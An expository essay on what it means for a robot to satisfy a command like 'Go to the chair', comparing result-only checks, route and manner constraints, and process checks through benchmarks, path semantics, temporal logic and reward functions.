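# Judging Whether a Robot Has Satisfied a Spoken or Written Command: Result, Route and Process

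## What it means to satisfy a command such as "Go to the chair"

A command is an instruction in ordinary language for an agent, here a robot or a computer program, to do something or bring something about. It is satisfied when that thing is done or brought about. When someone says "Go to the chair" and the robot moves, the speaker knows at once whether to repeat the order, but it is harder to say what the speaker has checked. Perhaps only where the robot stops matters, or perhaps its route, the damage it did, or whether it got there by its own action matters too. Engineers have to decide this whenever they write a test for a robot, and philosophers of language face the same question when they ask what an imperative sentence means.

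### A robot that took typed English

Crangle, Suppes and Michalowski used "Go to the chair" in *Types of Verbal Interaction With Instructable Robots*, a paper for a 1987 workshop on space robotics. It was their simplest example of a command that has no precise interpretation outside the situation in which it is given. An instructable robot, in their sense, takes instruction in a language such as English and uses it to extend the range of actions it can perform. Their examples came partly from a program that learned school arithmetic and partly from the Stanford/VA Robotic Aid, an arm on a wheeled base that Stanford University and the Veterans Administration hospital in Palo Alto were building for people paralyzed in all four limbs.

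Early users steered the Aid with single words. "Left!" could mean a turn or a sideways slide, of the arm or of the base, so the user had to add qualifiers to say which. Some people became skilled enough to prepare and serve food this way. But *A Natural-Language Interface to a Mobile Robot* (Michalowski, Crangle and Liang) reports that having to watch the robot constantly and use an unnatural vocabulary frustrated them, so the team tried plain English sentences typed at a terminal. *VA/Stanford Rehabilitation Robotics R&D Program* (Van der Loos, 1995), a history of the project, says that the disabled test users had no interest in learning how robots work. They cared less about how a task got done as long as they stayed in control.

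The Aid's software gave "go to" a crude but testable meaning. It turned "Go to the desk" into a routine called RegionSeeking, which drove the robot towards the nearest point of a region around the desk and kept recomputing that point on the way. The routine ended when a test called RobotInRegion? returned "true", meaning that the robot's centre was inside the region. The robot could not see the desk and relied on a flat map, drawn up beforehand, that showed each piece of furniture as a polygon.

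### Satisfied or violated, not true or false

Unlike "The chair is by the window", the command "Go to the chair" is neither true nor false, and *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* describes this as the philosophical consensus. This view creates a puzzle that logicians call Jørgensen's dilemma. If only sentences that can be true or false can be part of an inference, nothing follows from a command. Yet "Go to the chair" seems to follow from "Go to the chair and face the window".

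One option is to give commands values of their own. *New Foundations for Imperative Logic I* (Vranas 2008) treats a command as satisfied or violated, or, if it is conditional and its condition never comes about, as "avoided". The Robotic Aid accepted conditional commands, such as one to go over to the telephone when the bumpers are hit. If nothing touches the bumpers and the robot stays away from the telephone, the command is neither satisfied nor violated, and a test that can only return "pass" or "fail" cannot record that run correctly. Vranas also separates satisfaction from bindingness, which concerns whether the agent has a reason to do as told, so a robot can satisfy a command that it had good reason to refuse.

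Vranas argues that commands deserve a logic, using a case close to that of the Aid's users. A totally paralysed patient must choose between two robot nurses that read brain waves. One can translate only declarative sentences, and the other only imperatives. If the patient thinks "I want you to wipe my nose", the declarative nurse may take this as a report on the patient's state of mind, reply that it understands, and do nothing. Vranas concedes that "I command you to wipe my nose" would probably work, although it is also declarative, so the difference lies in what a sentence expresses rather than in its grammar.

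*Semantics for Nondeclaratives* (Boisvert and Ludwig, 2008) distinguishes statements from orders by their direction of fit. A statement is meant to match the world, while an order is meant to get the world to match it. This explains why an order that isn't carried out is not false. It does not settle whether satisfying the order depends only on where the robot ends up, or also on its journey, or also on why it ended up there.

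A command has to be complete before anything can match it. "Move forward" gives neither a distance nor a stopping point, so the Aid's grammar marked it as unfinished and the program asked the user how far to go. The grammar's label for a complete command was SATISFIED, which did not indicate whether the robot had obeyed. "Go to the chair" names an end point but may not identify a particular chair.

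### Which chair

If there are several chairs in the room, we can't judge whether the robot has satisfied the command until we know which one the speaker means. Crangle and colleagues say that the context determines this. If the robot can see only one chair, that chair may in many circumstances be the right one, even if there are others nearby. The same drive across the same room can therefore be right or wrong, depending on which way the robot was facing when the speaker gave the command.

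In *Context-fixing semantics for instructable robots*, Crangle and Suppes (1987) show how much the meaning of "next" depends on the situation. Suppose ten chairs stand in a row, and the robot is beside the second, facing the third. With no earlier conversation to suggest otherwise, "Go to the next chair" probably means the third. If the third and eighth chairs are cane and the rest are wooden, a robot told to "Clean the next wooden chair" should go to the fourth. Crangle and SuppesSt state this as a rule with three variables: an ordering R, a set S of things ordered by R, and a subset T of S that must contain the target. Starting from the present item a in S, "the next" is the first member of T that comes after a in the order R. In the example, S is the row of chairs, T the wooden ones, R the direction down the row, and a the second chair. Some of the variables are determined by the words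 of the command and the others by the robot's surroundings, but if the robot can't find an ordering, it has to ask.

Crangle and Suppes held that words are normally like this. An example from their arithmetic program is the command "Look at the top number". A sum with two columns has two top numbers, and the command refers to the one in the column the program is working on.

*3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter line, counting a command as ambiguous when missing or vague information would "compel an agent to rely on hazardous guesswork or request clarification". A standard example is "the chair" in a room with several chairs, while "the chair by the window" can be clear. Ding, Tang and colleagues collected about 22,000 commands for 703 scanned indoor scenes and tested whether ten existing models, released between 2023 and 2025, could tell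 the clear commands from the ambiguous ones. Without extra training, the best model reached 64 per cent, where guessing would give about half. Several models leaned heavily towards one answer. Robin3D caught only 7 per cent of the commands in which the intended object was unclear. LLaVA-Video caught 90 per cent of them, but called four in five clear commands ambiguous. Training on examples from the benchmark raised the models' scores to between 77 and 83 per cent.

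The two approaches can interpret the same command differently. A model in the test by Ding and colleagues receives the scene and the sentence, but not the earlier conversation or where the robot was looking, which the 1987 paper relied on to pick out the chair. Some commands that the benchmark counts as ambiguous would be clear to a robot that had been in the room for the preceding five minutes. When context isn't enough, asking the user can resolve the ambiguity. The planning system in *OntoPlan* (2026) was told to bring "the vase Anna gifted me" to "my bedroom" in a house with four bedrooms. It asked whether a certain vase was the right one and which bedroom was the user's. It reached the goal when the user answered, but not when it received a fixed automatic reply.

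The grader must also know which chair the command refers to. Many tests avoid this problem by accepting any object of the named kind, so they treat "the chair" as "a chair". Even then, the grader's labels can be wrong. *StopWatch* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examined a common benchmark for finding named objects in simulated homes and found robots marked as failures when they had reached valid targets, such as a couch that the annotators had labelled "sofa". The program that produced the training demonstrations scored 72 per cent under the official rules, and 96 per cent after the researchers merged synonyms and dropped the episodes with faulty labels.

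### Where the robot ends and how it got there

Suppose everyone agrees which chair the command refers to. The final state is the state of the world when the agent stops. The trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from the command until the agent stops. A result check tests only the final state, and a process check tests the trajectory or what caused the final state.

*IntentionNav* (2026) is a benchmark in which robots must work out from an indirect request what object a person wants. It includes two measures. Let d(t) be the robot's distance from the target at step t, let τ be the last step, and let r be a chosen radius.

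- Success rate (SR) credits a run if d(τ) ≤ r.
- Oracle success rate (OSR) credits a run if the smallest d(t), over all steps up to τ, is ≤ r.

SR checks the result. OSR can be passed at any step of the trajectory, so it is a process check, though a lenient one. Because the last step also counts, every run that passes SR passes OSR, but a run can pass OSR and fail SR. A process check is therefore not necessarily stricter than a result check.

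Both formulas need a value for r, which the command "Go to the chair" doesn't specify. A goal condition is a statement about the final state that a program can test, such as "the robot is within one metre of the chair", and somebody has to choose the number in it. The widely used Habitat simulator, as *OpenFrontier* (2026) quotes its rule, requires the robot to stop within one metre of any object of the right kind, at a spot from which the object can be seen. Other tests use different limits. In *Ask to Evolve* (2026), a robot looking for a bookcase with diamond-shaped compartments found the right one and reported its arrival, but failed because it had stopped 0.73 metres away and the limit was 0.25. *HarnessVLN* (2026) records a stop at 2.39 metres that passed on one benchmark and a stop at 2.15 metres that failed on another. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026), in which general-purpose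 models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did the steering, allowed one metre from a marked viewpoint, while the original evaluator allowed 0.1 metres.

Satisfying "go to" can depend on which way the robot faces as well as how close it stops. The trials in *AgenticJevNav* (2026) required the robot to stop within 1.6 metres of the target and face within 60 degrees of it. One robot stopped 1.45 metres away but failed because it faced 102 degrees away from the target. Whether "go to" includes facing the target is a question about what the words mean, and *AgenticJevNav* settled it before the robot moved.

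A goal condition also covers very little of the final state, which includes the whole room. A program that measures only the robot's distance to the chair will miss a lamp lying on the carpet. A broader goal condition would let a result check detect the lamp, but no result check can find a detour that leaves no trace in the room.

### One room and eight executions

An invented room makes the views easier to compare. It has a wooden chair by the window, a second chair at a desk, a floor lamp, and a robot at the door, five metres from the window. A person on the sofa has just been talking about the wooden chair and now says "Go to the chair", which both the person and the robot take to mean that one. The goal condition is that the robot is within one metre of the wooden chair. Eight things might happen next.

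1. The robot drives straight to the chair and stops beside it.
2. It takes a long detour around the room, then stops beside the chair.
3. It arrives and stops beside the chair, but knocks over the lamp on the way.
4. It touches the chair, drives on and stops at the far wall, three metres away.
5. It drives towards the chair and stops 2.5 metres short.
6. It breaks down halfway, and a person pushes it the rest of the way.
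7. It stays at the door, and someone carries the chair over and sets it down next to the robot.
8. It drives to the chair at the desk and stops there.

In executions 6 and 7, the final state is the state of the room after the pushing or carrying ends. The robot ends at the same spot on the floor in executions 1, 2, 3 and 6, so its position alone does not distinguish those four.

Several of these executions occur in practice. Driving past the target, as in execution 4, is among the most common failures of current systems. One navigation program that Liu and colleagues studied came within 0.25 metres of its goal in 76 per cent of episodes but succeeded in only 52 per cent, mostly because it did not detect that it had arrived. When they gave it the correct list of objects in view and the correct distance to the goal, it succeeded in 89 per cent. *AgenticJevNav* reports three trials that resemble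 a milder form of execution 5. In each, the system declared the task complete at about 1.83 metres, just outside the 1.6-metre limit. *HarnessVLN* describes a case close to execution 8, in which a robot estimated that it was within a metre of the target it had selected but was 6.48 metres from the real goal. Executions 6 and 7 are harder to find in such tests, many of which run in simulated houses with nobody to push a robot or carry a chair.

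Four views differ on which executions satisfy the command. On the first, only the result counts. The 1987 paper's remark that ordinary language is oriented towards results supports this view. On the second, the words can also specify the route or the manner, as in "Go to the chair along the wall". The third adds conditions that the speaker expects but does not state, such as that nothing gets knocked over. The fourth requires that the robot itself bring about the result by carrying out the command.

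## The view that only the result counts

If only the result counts, the robot has satisfied "Go to the chair" once it is at the chair, whatever happened on the way. One argument for this view comes from how people talk, and another from how robots cope with change. Engineers have designed many machines around this view.

### What speakers have in mind

Crangle and colleagues note that the command "Pick up the cup and put it on the saucer" describes the scene the speaker wants to see but not how the arm should move. They hold that ordinary language typically leaves out such detail because ordinary thinking does. People pick up cups and flick switches without attending to the movements, and nobody can put into words the exact trajectory of a walk across a room, or of a die from the throw until it comes to rest. A person who asks for the book on the table therefore seldom has an algorithm in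 mind, and Crangle and colleagues conclude that the agent's path is "not part of the meaning" of the request.

A speaker can say "Go to the table", or add a path or manner when they want one, as in "Go to the table, performing pirouettes along the way". If the short command already prescribed a way of moving, the pirouettes would either repeat it or contradict it. Crangle and colleagues propose that an interpretation should ideally add no restriction that the speaker did not state.

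This argument doesn't show that only the result counts. If the speaker has no particular path in mind, the command doesn't specify one, but it doesn't follow that every path is acceptable. A customer who orders a sandwich has no particular sandwich in mind but may still send back a mouldy one. Crangle and colleagues did not conclude that every path is acceptable, since they thought that a robot that knocks over a chair while fetching the book satisfies the request only partially or poorly.

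### Many ways to the same place

A robot that has learned to reach the chair by driving four metres forward and turning left will fail if somebody moves the sofa into its path. Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues (2017) make this objection in *Grounding Natural Language Instructions to Semantic Goal Representations for Abstraction and Generalization* to earlier systems that turned a sentence directly into a fixed sequence of actions. A robot that works from the intended end state can look for another route. In a similar example from the 1987 paper, an operator teaches a robot to pick up a cup by the handle and keep it upright, but some cups have no handle, and the robot may need to tilt an empty cup to get it through a narrow space.

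MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015), in *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, built a system on this idea. It learned from demonstrations to translate English commands into reward functions, which score a robot on what it achieves. A planning program then chose the actions. The translations also worked in new environments and on a robot with a different set of actions. A fixed list of actions could not have transferred to the second robot, which might have lacked some of them.

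The agents in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) had even more freedom in how they carried out a task. For each of six household tasks, they received a description and a series of pictures from a successful run, but not the actions that produced it, and they had 128 practice episodes in which to write their own control program. However, the pictures showed intermediate stages as well as the final state.

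Letting the robot choose how to carry out each command can cause trouble when commands come in a series. Crangle and colleagues imagine an operator who wants the Robotic Aid to shift a table. The operator tells it to move towards the table while avoiding the chair, then to go to the other side of the table, and then to go two feet west and six inches north and push. If the robot starts slightly further west than the operator assumed, it passes the chair on the other side and reaches a different spot by the table. It has satisfied the first two commands, but it starts the measured moves from the wrong place. Crangle and colleagues considered fixing exactly where "Go to the table" ends but decided against it, because people don't use the phrase that precisely. They wanted the operator to correct the robot as it worked.

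### From a sentence to a goal condition

Arumugam and colleagues translate "Take the block to the blue room" into "blockInRoom block0 roomIsBlue", a statement that is true when the block is in the blue room. The robot receives a reward of 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The statement identifies the room by its colour because the robot would go to the wrong place if it relied on a room number and the layout changed.

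Some commands are harder to treat as descriptions of a result. The same system represented "Go up three spaces" as "goUp 3", which is an instruction to act. One could restate the command as a result, that the robot is three spaces above where it began, but then a robot that wandered around the whole building first would also satisfy it.

For a scene with a red chair, Williams, Gopalan and colleagues, in *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision*, translate "Go to the chair" as:

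near(the(λx.agent(x)), the(λy.red(y) ∧ chair(y)))

The part beginning with λy is a test that an object passes if it is red and a chair. "The" picks out the object that passes, and "near" is true when the agent is next to that object. The program decides which object "the" refers to from the state of the world when the user gives the command. If G is the set of goal states in which the whole formula is true, the reward for taking action a in state s is:

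R(s, a) = 1 if s is in G, and 0 otherwise

The reward does not depend on the action a, so the robot earns the same reward for reaching a state whichever path it takes.

Williams and colleagues collected commands by hiring people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each person saw three pairs of pictures showing a simulated home before and after the robot had done a task. The task was the same in all three pairs, but the layout differed. The person then wrote one command that would produce the change in every pair, such as "Move close to the chair". During training, the program accepted a formula as a translation only if it was false in every "before" state and true in every "after" state. This check needed no path, so training was orders of magnitude faster than in a version that planned a path for each candidate formula. That version took more than six hours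 to learn from 50 commands when it planned far enough ahead to reach the goals.

The researchers gathered 2,211 commands for 23 tasks and removed 174 that were vague or wrong. The program then reached an F1 score of 0.82 on commands it had not seen, compared with 0.64 with the bad commands left in. F1 combines the share of a program's answers that are right with the share of all cases it gets right, and a perfect score is 1. A translation counted as right if it fitted the before and after states, so the score measures how well the program understood the sentence, not how well a robot drove.

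This success is weak evidence that people naturally speak in results, because the people who wrote the commands saw no movement and so had no route to describe. One final state can also fit several commands. In an earlier paper with the same title, Williams, Rhee and colleagues (2017) reported that their program confused being near an object with being in a room. When a red chair stands in a red room, a robot beside the chair satisfies both "go to the red chair" and "go to the red room". More examples reduced the problem. In the later study, the F1 score rose from 0.71 with one pair of states per command to 0.75 with two and 0.82 with three.

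In a test on a real robot, Williams and colleagues told a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, to "get to the right of the block" and expected it to drive around the block. The planner computed that moving the block was more efficient, so the robot moved it. The goal condition was true at the end. The researchers blamed their formula, which did not require a landmark to stay where it was. Someone who believes that only the result counts can accept this diagnosis, because a result check can compare the block's final position with its starting position. The researchers' concession that a command such as "walk carefully along the river" cannot be modelled as a goal state is a bigger problem for this view.

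### Household chores as lists of conditions

Benchmarks for household robots apply the same method to longer tasks. Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019), in *ALFRED*, presented a set of simulated chores with commands such as "Put a hot potato slice on the counter". This command has four goal conditions:

- A potato is sliced.
- A potato slice is hot.
- A potato slice is on a counter.
- The same slice is both hot and on a counter.

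The robot succeeds only if all four conditions are true at the end of the run, but it also gets partial credit for the conditions it meets. If it slices the potato and puts a cold slice on the counter, it gets 2/4. If it heats one slice, leaves it in the microwave and puts another on the counter, it gets 3/4, because the fourth condition requires the heated slice to be the one on the counter.

ALFRED also gives the robot step-by-step instructions, such as "Walk to the coffee maker on the right", but success does not depend on following them. The trajectory matters only because a run ends after 1,000 steps or more than ten failed actions, such as bumping into a wall, and because a separate score reduces the credit for long runs.

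The best program in the 2019 ALFRED paper completed at most 4 per cent of the tasks, while people using a keyboard and mouse completed 91 per cent. By 2022, according to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), the best program completed 40 per cent in familiar rooms and 36 per cent in new ones. Later work still uses ALFRED's way of scoring. The EmbodiedBench challenge ranks entries by their average success rate on a newer version of ALFRED, called EB-ALFRED, and on a navigation test. *DAIL* (2025) used only ALFRED's "go to" steps, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

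Srivastava, Li and colleagues (2021), in *BEHAVIOR*, state the result view almost as a definition. An activity, for them, is a set of possible starting states and a set of acceptable goal states, and the agent has to get from one of the former to any of the latter. They describe these sets in a logical language called BDDL. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024) gives an example in which the goal is to pair apples with jars. With two of each, apple 1 can go in jar 1 and apple 2 in jar 2, or the other way round. The score, Q, gives the robot the benefit of whichever arrangement it has come closest to:

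Q = the maximum, over all acceptable arrangements C, of (conditions in C that are true) / (conditions in C)

If apple 1 is in jar 1 and apple 2 is still on the table, one arrangement is half complete and the other has not begun, so Q is 1/2.

*BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) extended the collection to 1,000 activities. People without technical training supplied the goal conditions. Each activity has only one definition, which reflects one person's idea of when the chore is finished. For assembling gift baskets, for example, the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *call for participation* gives the condition "all candles must end up inside the baskets".

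The annual competition based on these activities places few restrictions on how robots complete them. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025) allowed any type of control method and used Q as its only measure. The challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* for 2026 let teams bring their own simulated robot but forbade robots to read information such as the positions of objects directly from the simulator. The second-placed team tested its system with a time limit of 1.5 times the average a person needed (*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, 2026). Restrictions like these make a contest fair and difficult, but they are not part of the command "put the candles in the baskets".

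Scores have risen quickly. The Robot Learning Collective won in 2025 with a Q of 26 per cent on 50 tasks. In November 2026 a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, described in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), reached 64 per cent on the 100 tasks of the new edition's public set, but it fully completed only 45 per cent of its runs. A robot can therefore meet most of the goal conditions and still leave more than half of its commands unsatisfied. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* justifies partial credit as a smoother way to compare systems, which does not imply that a command can be 64 per cent satisfied. Some commands, such as "Go to the chair", have only one condition, so a robot that stops halfway would score zero.

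### How near counts as "at the chair"

That one condition must still specify how close the robot has to get. The program that Williams and colleagues trained had to learn that "go to" means getting inside a room but getting close to a block. A chair is like a block, so the robot only has to get close to it.

Many navigation tests count a robot as successful if it stops within three metres of the goal. The Room-to-Room benchmark of 2018 made this limit common. Its robots jumped between fixed camera positions, often about two metres apart, so the limit allowed an error of roughly one position. This was sensible for that simulator, but it has little to do with what people mean by "go to".

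In the room with the wooden chair, the three-metre limit changes several verdicts. The robot in execution 5 stops 2.5 metres short, so it fails with a one-metre limit but passes with a three-metre limit, although it has covered only half the distance from the door. The robot in execution 4 touches the chair and then stops exactly three metres away, so it passes only if the rule is "at most three metres" rather than "less than three metres". The robot in execution 8 goes to the wrong chair, but it could still pass if the desk is within three metres of the window, because it would then be close enough to the right chair.

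The speaker's purpose is a better guide to the distance. A robot taking a cup from someone in the chair must be within arm's reach, while one photographing the chair might do better from three metres. Speakers often don't state their purpose, so whoever writes the test has to guess it. On the result view, this guess is part of interpreting the command, so two people who agree that only the result counts can still disagree about execution 5.

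### Whether the robot has to stop there

No choice of radius settles execution 4, because the robot touched the chair. The oracle success rate counts the robot's closest approach, so it passes this run at any radius, while a result check with a one-metre limit fails it. The measure is called "oracle" because an all-knowing adviser could have told the robot when to stop.

English gives some support to both. In "Go to the chair, then go to the far wall", the robot satisfies the first half by reaching the chair, and nobody expects it to stay. Execution 4 would be a good response to that command. But the person on the sofa never mentioned the wall, and would now have to say "Go to the chair" again. When a command ends with a destination, it is natural to expect the robot to be there when it has finished.

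Designers build this expectation into their systems in different ways. In the model that Williams and colleagues use, goal states are terminal, so the run ends as soon as the robot enters one. Execution 4 cannot occur there because the robot cannot drive on. A robot in ALFRED has to choose a "stop" action, and the grader examines the state at the end of the run. In *RoboQuest* (2026), a benchmark of search and manipulation tasks, the grader freezes the scene when the robot first presses a submit button, when it stops or when its budget runs out. Under such a rule, a robot that happened to be passing the chair when time ran out would get credit for going to it.

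The requirement to stop can also apply to the objects a robot handles. Some *RoboQuest* tasks require objects to be released, still and supported, so a vessel about to topple does not count as placed. *RoboQuest*'s partial scores are less strict. In one task, the robot keeps its credit for opening a compartment even if it later closes the compartment, so two identical final scenes can have different scores.

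### Eight verdicts

The table applies three versions of the rule to the eight executions. It assumes that the two chairs are more than three metres apart, that the robot in execution 8 never comes within a metre of the wooden chair, and that a distance exactly at the limit counts as within it.

| Execution | Stops within 1 m | Stops within 3 m | Comes within 1 m at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drives straight to the chair | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
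| 2. Takes a long detour | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| 3. Knocks over the lamp | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| 4. Touches the chair and drives on | Not satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| 5. Stops 2.5 m short | Not satisfied | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| 6. Breaks down and is pushed | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| 7. Stays put while someone brings the chair | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
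| 8. Goes to the chair at the desk | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |

The rule that the robot must stop within one metre gives the most plausible results. Under this rule, execution 2 satisfies the command because the robot ends up at the chair, though its detour may annoy the person on the sofa. The results for executions 3, 6 and 7 are harder to accept.

One defence of those verdicts is that the speaker has no reason to repeat the command, because the robot and the chair are together, as the speaker wanted. But people also stop repeating a command when they change their minds or lose patience, so the lack of a reason to repeat it does not show that the robot satisfied it.

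A better defence is to improve the goal condition. In execution 3, it could require the lamp to be upright, if somebody thought of the lamp beforehand. In execution 7, it could require the robot to be where the chair stood when the speaker gave the command. The Robotic Aid's software worked roughly this way, driving the robot to a region on a fixed map, so it would have left the robot at the window, next to an empty patch of floor. A fixed place also gives the wrong answer if someone moves the chair a little to one side and the robot sensibly follows it.

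This kind of repair does not work for Execution 6. A goal condition that required the robot to be in working order would rule out this run, but it would also rule out a robot that drove to the chair by itself and broke down on arrival, and it would accept a working robot that somebody had pushed all the way from the door. A test of the final state cannot distinguish a pushed robot from one that drove if both end up in the same condition at the same spot.

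## The view that the words can also fix the route or the manner

Sometimes a speaker cares how the robot gets somewhere and says so. Crangle and colleagues give four commands: "Go to the table", "Go to the table, avoiding the chair", "Go to the table by skirting around the back of the chair" and "Go to the table, performing pirouettes along the way". A robot could obey any of them and stop at the same spot. The second command rules out part of the floor, the third specifies a route and the fourth specifies a style of movement. Their rule against adding unstated restrictions favours the result view for the first command, but the other three include explicit restrictions.

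A small change in word order can determine whether a command also restricts the route. In "Go to the next chair to the left", the word "left" helps identify the chair, and the robot may approach it from any side. In "Go left to the next chair", Crangle and colleagues treat "left" as an extra constraint on where to go. If both commands refer to the same chair, a robot that reaches it by initially swinging out to the right satisfies only the first command.

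The Robotic Aid's software already worked this way. It ran "Move towards the table" as the region-seeking routine and "Move three feet forward" as a steering routine that ended when a distance counter reached three feet. For "Continue going towards the door until you have moved forward six feet", it used the door only for direction and the distance travelled to determine when to stop. Crangle and colleagues concluded that no single definition of "move" could cover all three commands.

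On this view, a robot satisfies a command when its trajectory fits everything the words specify. Depending on the command, the words may specify only the end of the trajectory or all of it.

### Wiping and cleaning

*Reflections on Manner/Result Complementarity* (Rappaport Hovav and Levin, 2010) divides many action verbs into manner verbs, such as "wipe", "scrub" and "run", which name a way of acting, and result verbs, such as "clean", "break" and "arrive", which name a change. "I wiped the table, but it is still dirty" makes sense, while "I cleaned the table, but it is still dirty" sounds like a contradiction.

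A robot told to clean a stained table can use a cloth, a sponge or a jet of steam, but it has failed if the stain is still there. A robot told to wipe the table has to move something across the surface, and doing so counts as wiping even if the stain remains. If the table was already spotless, inspecting it afterwards may not show whether the robot wiped it.

Rappaport Hovav and Levin also make the stronger claim that a single verb never encodes both a manner and a result. Beavers and Koontz-Garboden (2012) dispute this in *Manner and Result in the Roots of Verbal Meaning*, with cooking verbs among their counterexamples. A robot told to fry an egg plausibly has to produce a cooked egg and use hot fat to cook it. The dispute matters less to someone writing a test, because a verb that encodes both needs both checks. Speakers can also combine the two with an extra word, as in "Wipe the table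 clean".

"Go" does not specify a manner of movement. A robot can go to the chair on wheels or on legs, whereas "Roll to the chair" would rule out legs. Most of what "Go to the chair" specifies about the journey must therefore come from "to".

### Paths to, along and around

Zwarts (2005), in *Prepositional Aspect and the Algebra of Paths*, treats a phrase such as "to the chair" as describing a set of paths. A path p assigns a position p(i) to every number i from 0 to 1, so p(0) is the start, p(1) is the end, and the numbers between them cover the journey. In a simplified form:

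- "to the chair" describes the paths where p(1) is at the chair and p(0) is not.
- "along the wall" describes the paths where p(i) is beside the wall for every i.

The condition for "to" restricts only the two ends of a path, so a path to the chair still qualifies if its middle is replaced with a trip around the sofa. The condition for "along" applies at every point, so one excursion into the middle of the room excludes the path from the set.

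"Around the chair" also depends on the whole path. The robot's direction, as seen from the chair, has to sweep through a full circle or a good part of one. A robot that drives all the way around and stops where it began has the same start and end as one that never moved. It isn't clear how much of a circle is enough, since a detour past one side of the chair can also count as going around it. A tester has to settle this, just as with the radius for "at the chair", but every reading depends on the route between start and end.

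When a speaker combines two phrases, the robot needs a path that belongs to both sets. "Go to the chair along the wall" describes the paths that end at the chair and follow the wall. An extra phrase can remove paths from the set but never add any. This makes precise the 1987 rule that an interpreter should keep every path the speaker's words have not removed.

The robot's positions alone aren't enough to judge whether it has satisfied all four of the 1987 commands. A pirouette changes the robot's orientation but hardly its position, so a path with pirouettes and a path without them may be the same path in Zwarts's sense. A test for pirouettes also needs a record of the robot's orientation along the trajectory.

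### A logic of eventually, always and until

Engineers often write such tests in linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977 for reasoning about programs. It starts from simple statements that are true or false at each step of a run, such as "the robot is at the table". Three operators then connect the steps:

- F p, read "eventually p", is true of a run if p is true at some step.
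- G p, read "always p", is true if p is true at every step.
- p U q, read "p until q", is true if q is true at some step and p is true at every step before it.

The symbols ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and". "Go to the table, always avoiding the chair" becomes:

F table ∧ G ¬chair

For "Visit the desk only after the shelf", the pattern comes from Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*:

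F desk ∧ (¬desk U shelf)

The first part requires the robot to visit the desk, and the second requires it to stay away from the desk until it has reached the shelf.

Here are four short runs, with the robot's place at each step.

| Run | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | door | open floor | open floor | table |
| B | door | chair | open floor | table |
| C | door | shelf | desk | door |
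| D | door | desk | shelf | door |

Under the first formula, run A satisfies the command but run B does not. Both reach the table, so F table is true of both. G ¬chair is true of A but false of B, because chair is true at step 1 of B.

Runs C and D test the second formula. Both include a visit to the desk. In C, the robot reaches the shelf at step 1 without having been at the desk, so the "until" part is true and the run satisfies the command. In D, the robot is at the desk at step 1, before it has reached the shelf, so the "until" part is false and the run does not satisfy the command.

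Suppose that the robot leaves no marks, so that A and B end with the room in the same state, and so do C and D. Any result check must then give both runs in a pair the same verdict, so it will misjudge one of them. Including more of the room in the goal condition helped with the lamp, but it doesn't help here because nothing in the room differs between the two runs.

English sentences that sound alike can need different formulas. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) discusses a robot that has to visit a kitchen and then a fridge. Applied to the shelf and the desk, Quartey's formula is F(shelf ∧ F desk), which requires a visit to the shelf and a visit to the desk at that time or later. A robot that goes to the desk, then the shelf, then the desk again satisfies this formula but violates "only after the shelf", because it first visited the desk before the shelf.

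"Always" causes a different problem. LTL normally describes runs that never end, and Quartey points out that a safe run so far cannot establish that the robot will avoid something for ever. If the restriction is meant to apply only on the way to the goal, he writes it as:

¬chair U (table ∧ ¬chair)

Once the robot reaches the table, this formula no longer restricts where it goes. A speaker who says "Go to the table, avoiding the chair" probably means this, since "avoiding the chair" describes the trip to the table.

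### Giving the test a memory

A tester can distinguish C from D without keeping the whole trajectory, by recording only which of four states the run is in: "neither visited", "shelf visited", "desk visited after shelf" or "desk visited too early". Run C starts in "neither visited", moves to "shelf visited" and then to "desk visited after shelf". Run D moves from "neither visited" to "desk visited too early" and stays there.

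If we count the memory as part of the state, the two runs end in different states. Both end at the door, but C's memory reads "desk visited after shelf" and D's reads "desk visited too early". For "avoiding the chair", one bit recording whether the robot has been near the chair would distinguish A from B. As Liu, Yang and colleagues note, every LTL formula can be converted into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of such memory entries and rules for moving between them. Planning programs use the same technique, choosing each action based on the robot's position and the current entry.

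The test again looks only at a final state, and someone who holds the result view might say that this rescues it. But the memory is a summary of the trajectory, not something in the room, and somebody had to watch or log the robot as it drove. A person who walks in at the end can look at the robot and the desk but can't learn about the entry from either.

The memory also records only what its designer named. To test for pirouettes, somebody has to supply a statement such as "the robot is spinning" and a way of measuring it. Basic LTL can express the order of events but not their length in seconds, so "wait by the desk for a minute" needs a clock or an agreed number of steps. Williams and colleagues could not express walking carefully along the river as a goal state, and "carefully" remains hard to test until somebody defines careful walking.

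### Tasks that no ordinary reward function expresses

Many robots learn from rewards instead of formulas. The reward functions in the previous section gave 1 for reaching a goal state, but a designer can also add or subtract reward at each step. If the robot loses reward for being near the chair, run A scores higher than run B. A reward function can therefore check some features of a route without any memory of earlier steps.

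Order is harder to score. C and D visit the same places the same number of times, so they tie if the score only adds a fixed number of points for each place visited.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that in some environments there are tasks that no Markov reward function can express. A reward function is Markov if the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The result holds whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies (rules that fix the robot's action in each state), a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. One example is "always move the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the robot's position. No Markov reward function makes the four acceptable policies (always left, always right, always up, always down) better than all the others.

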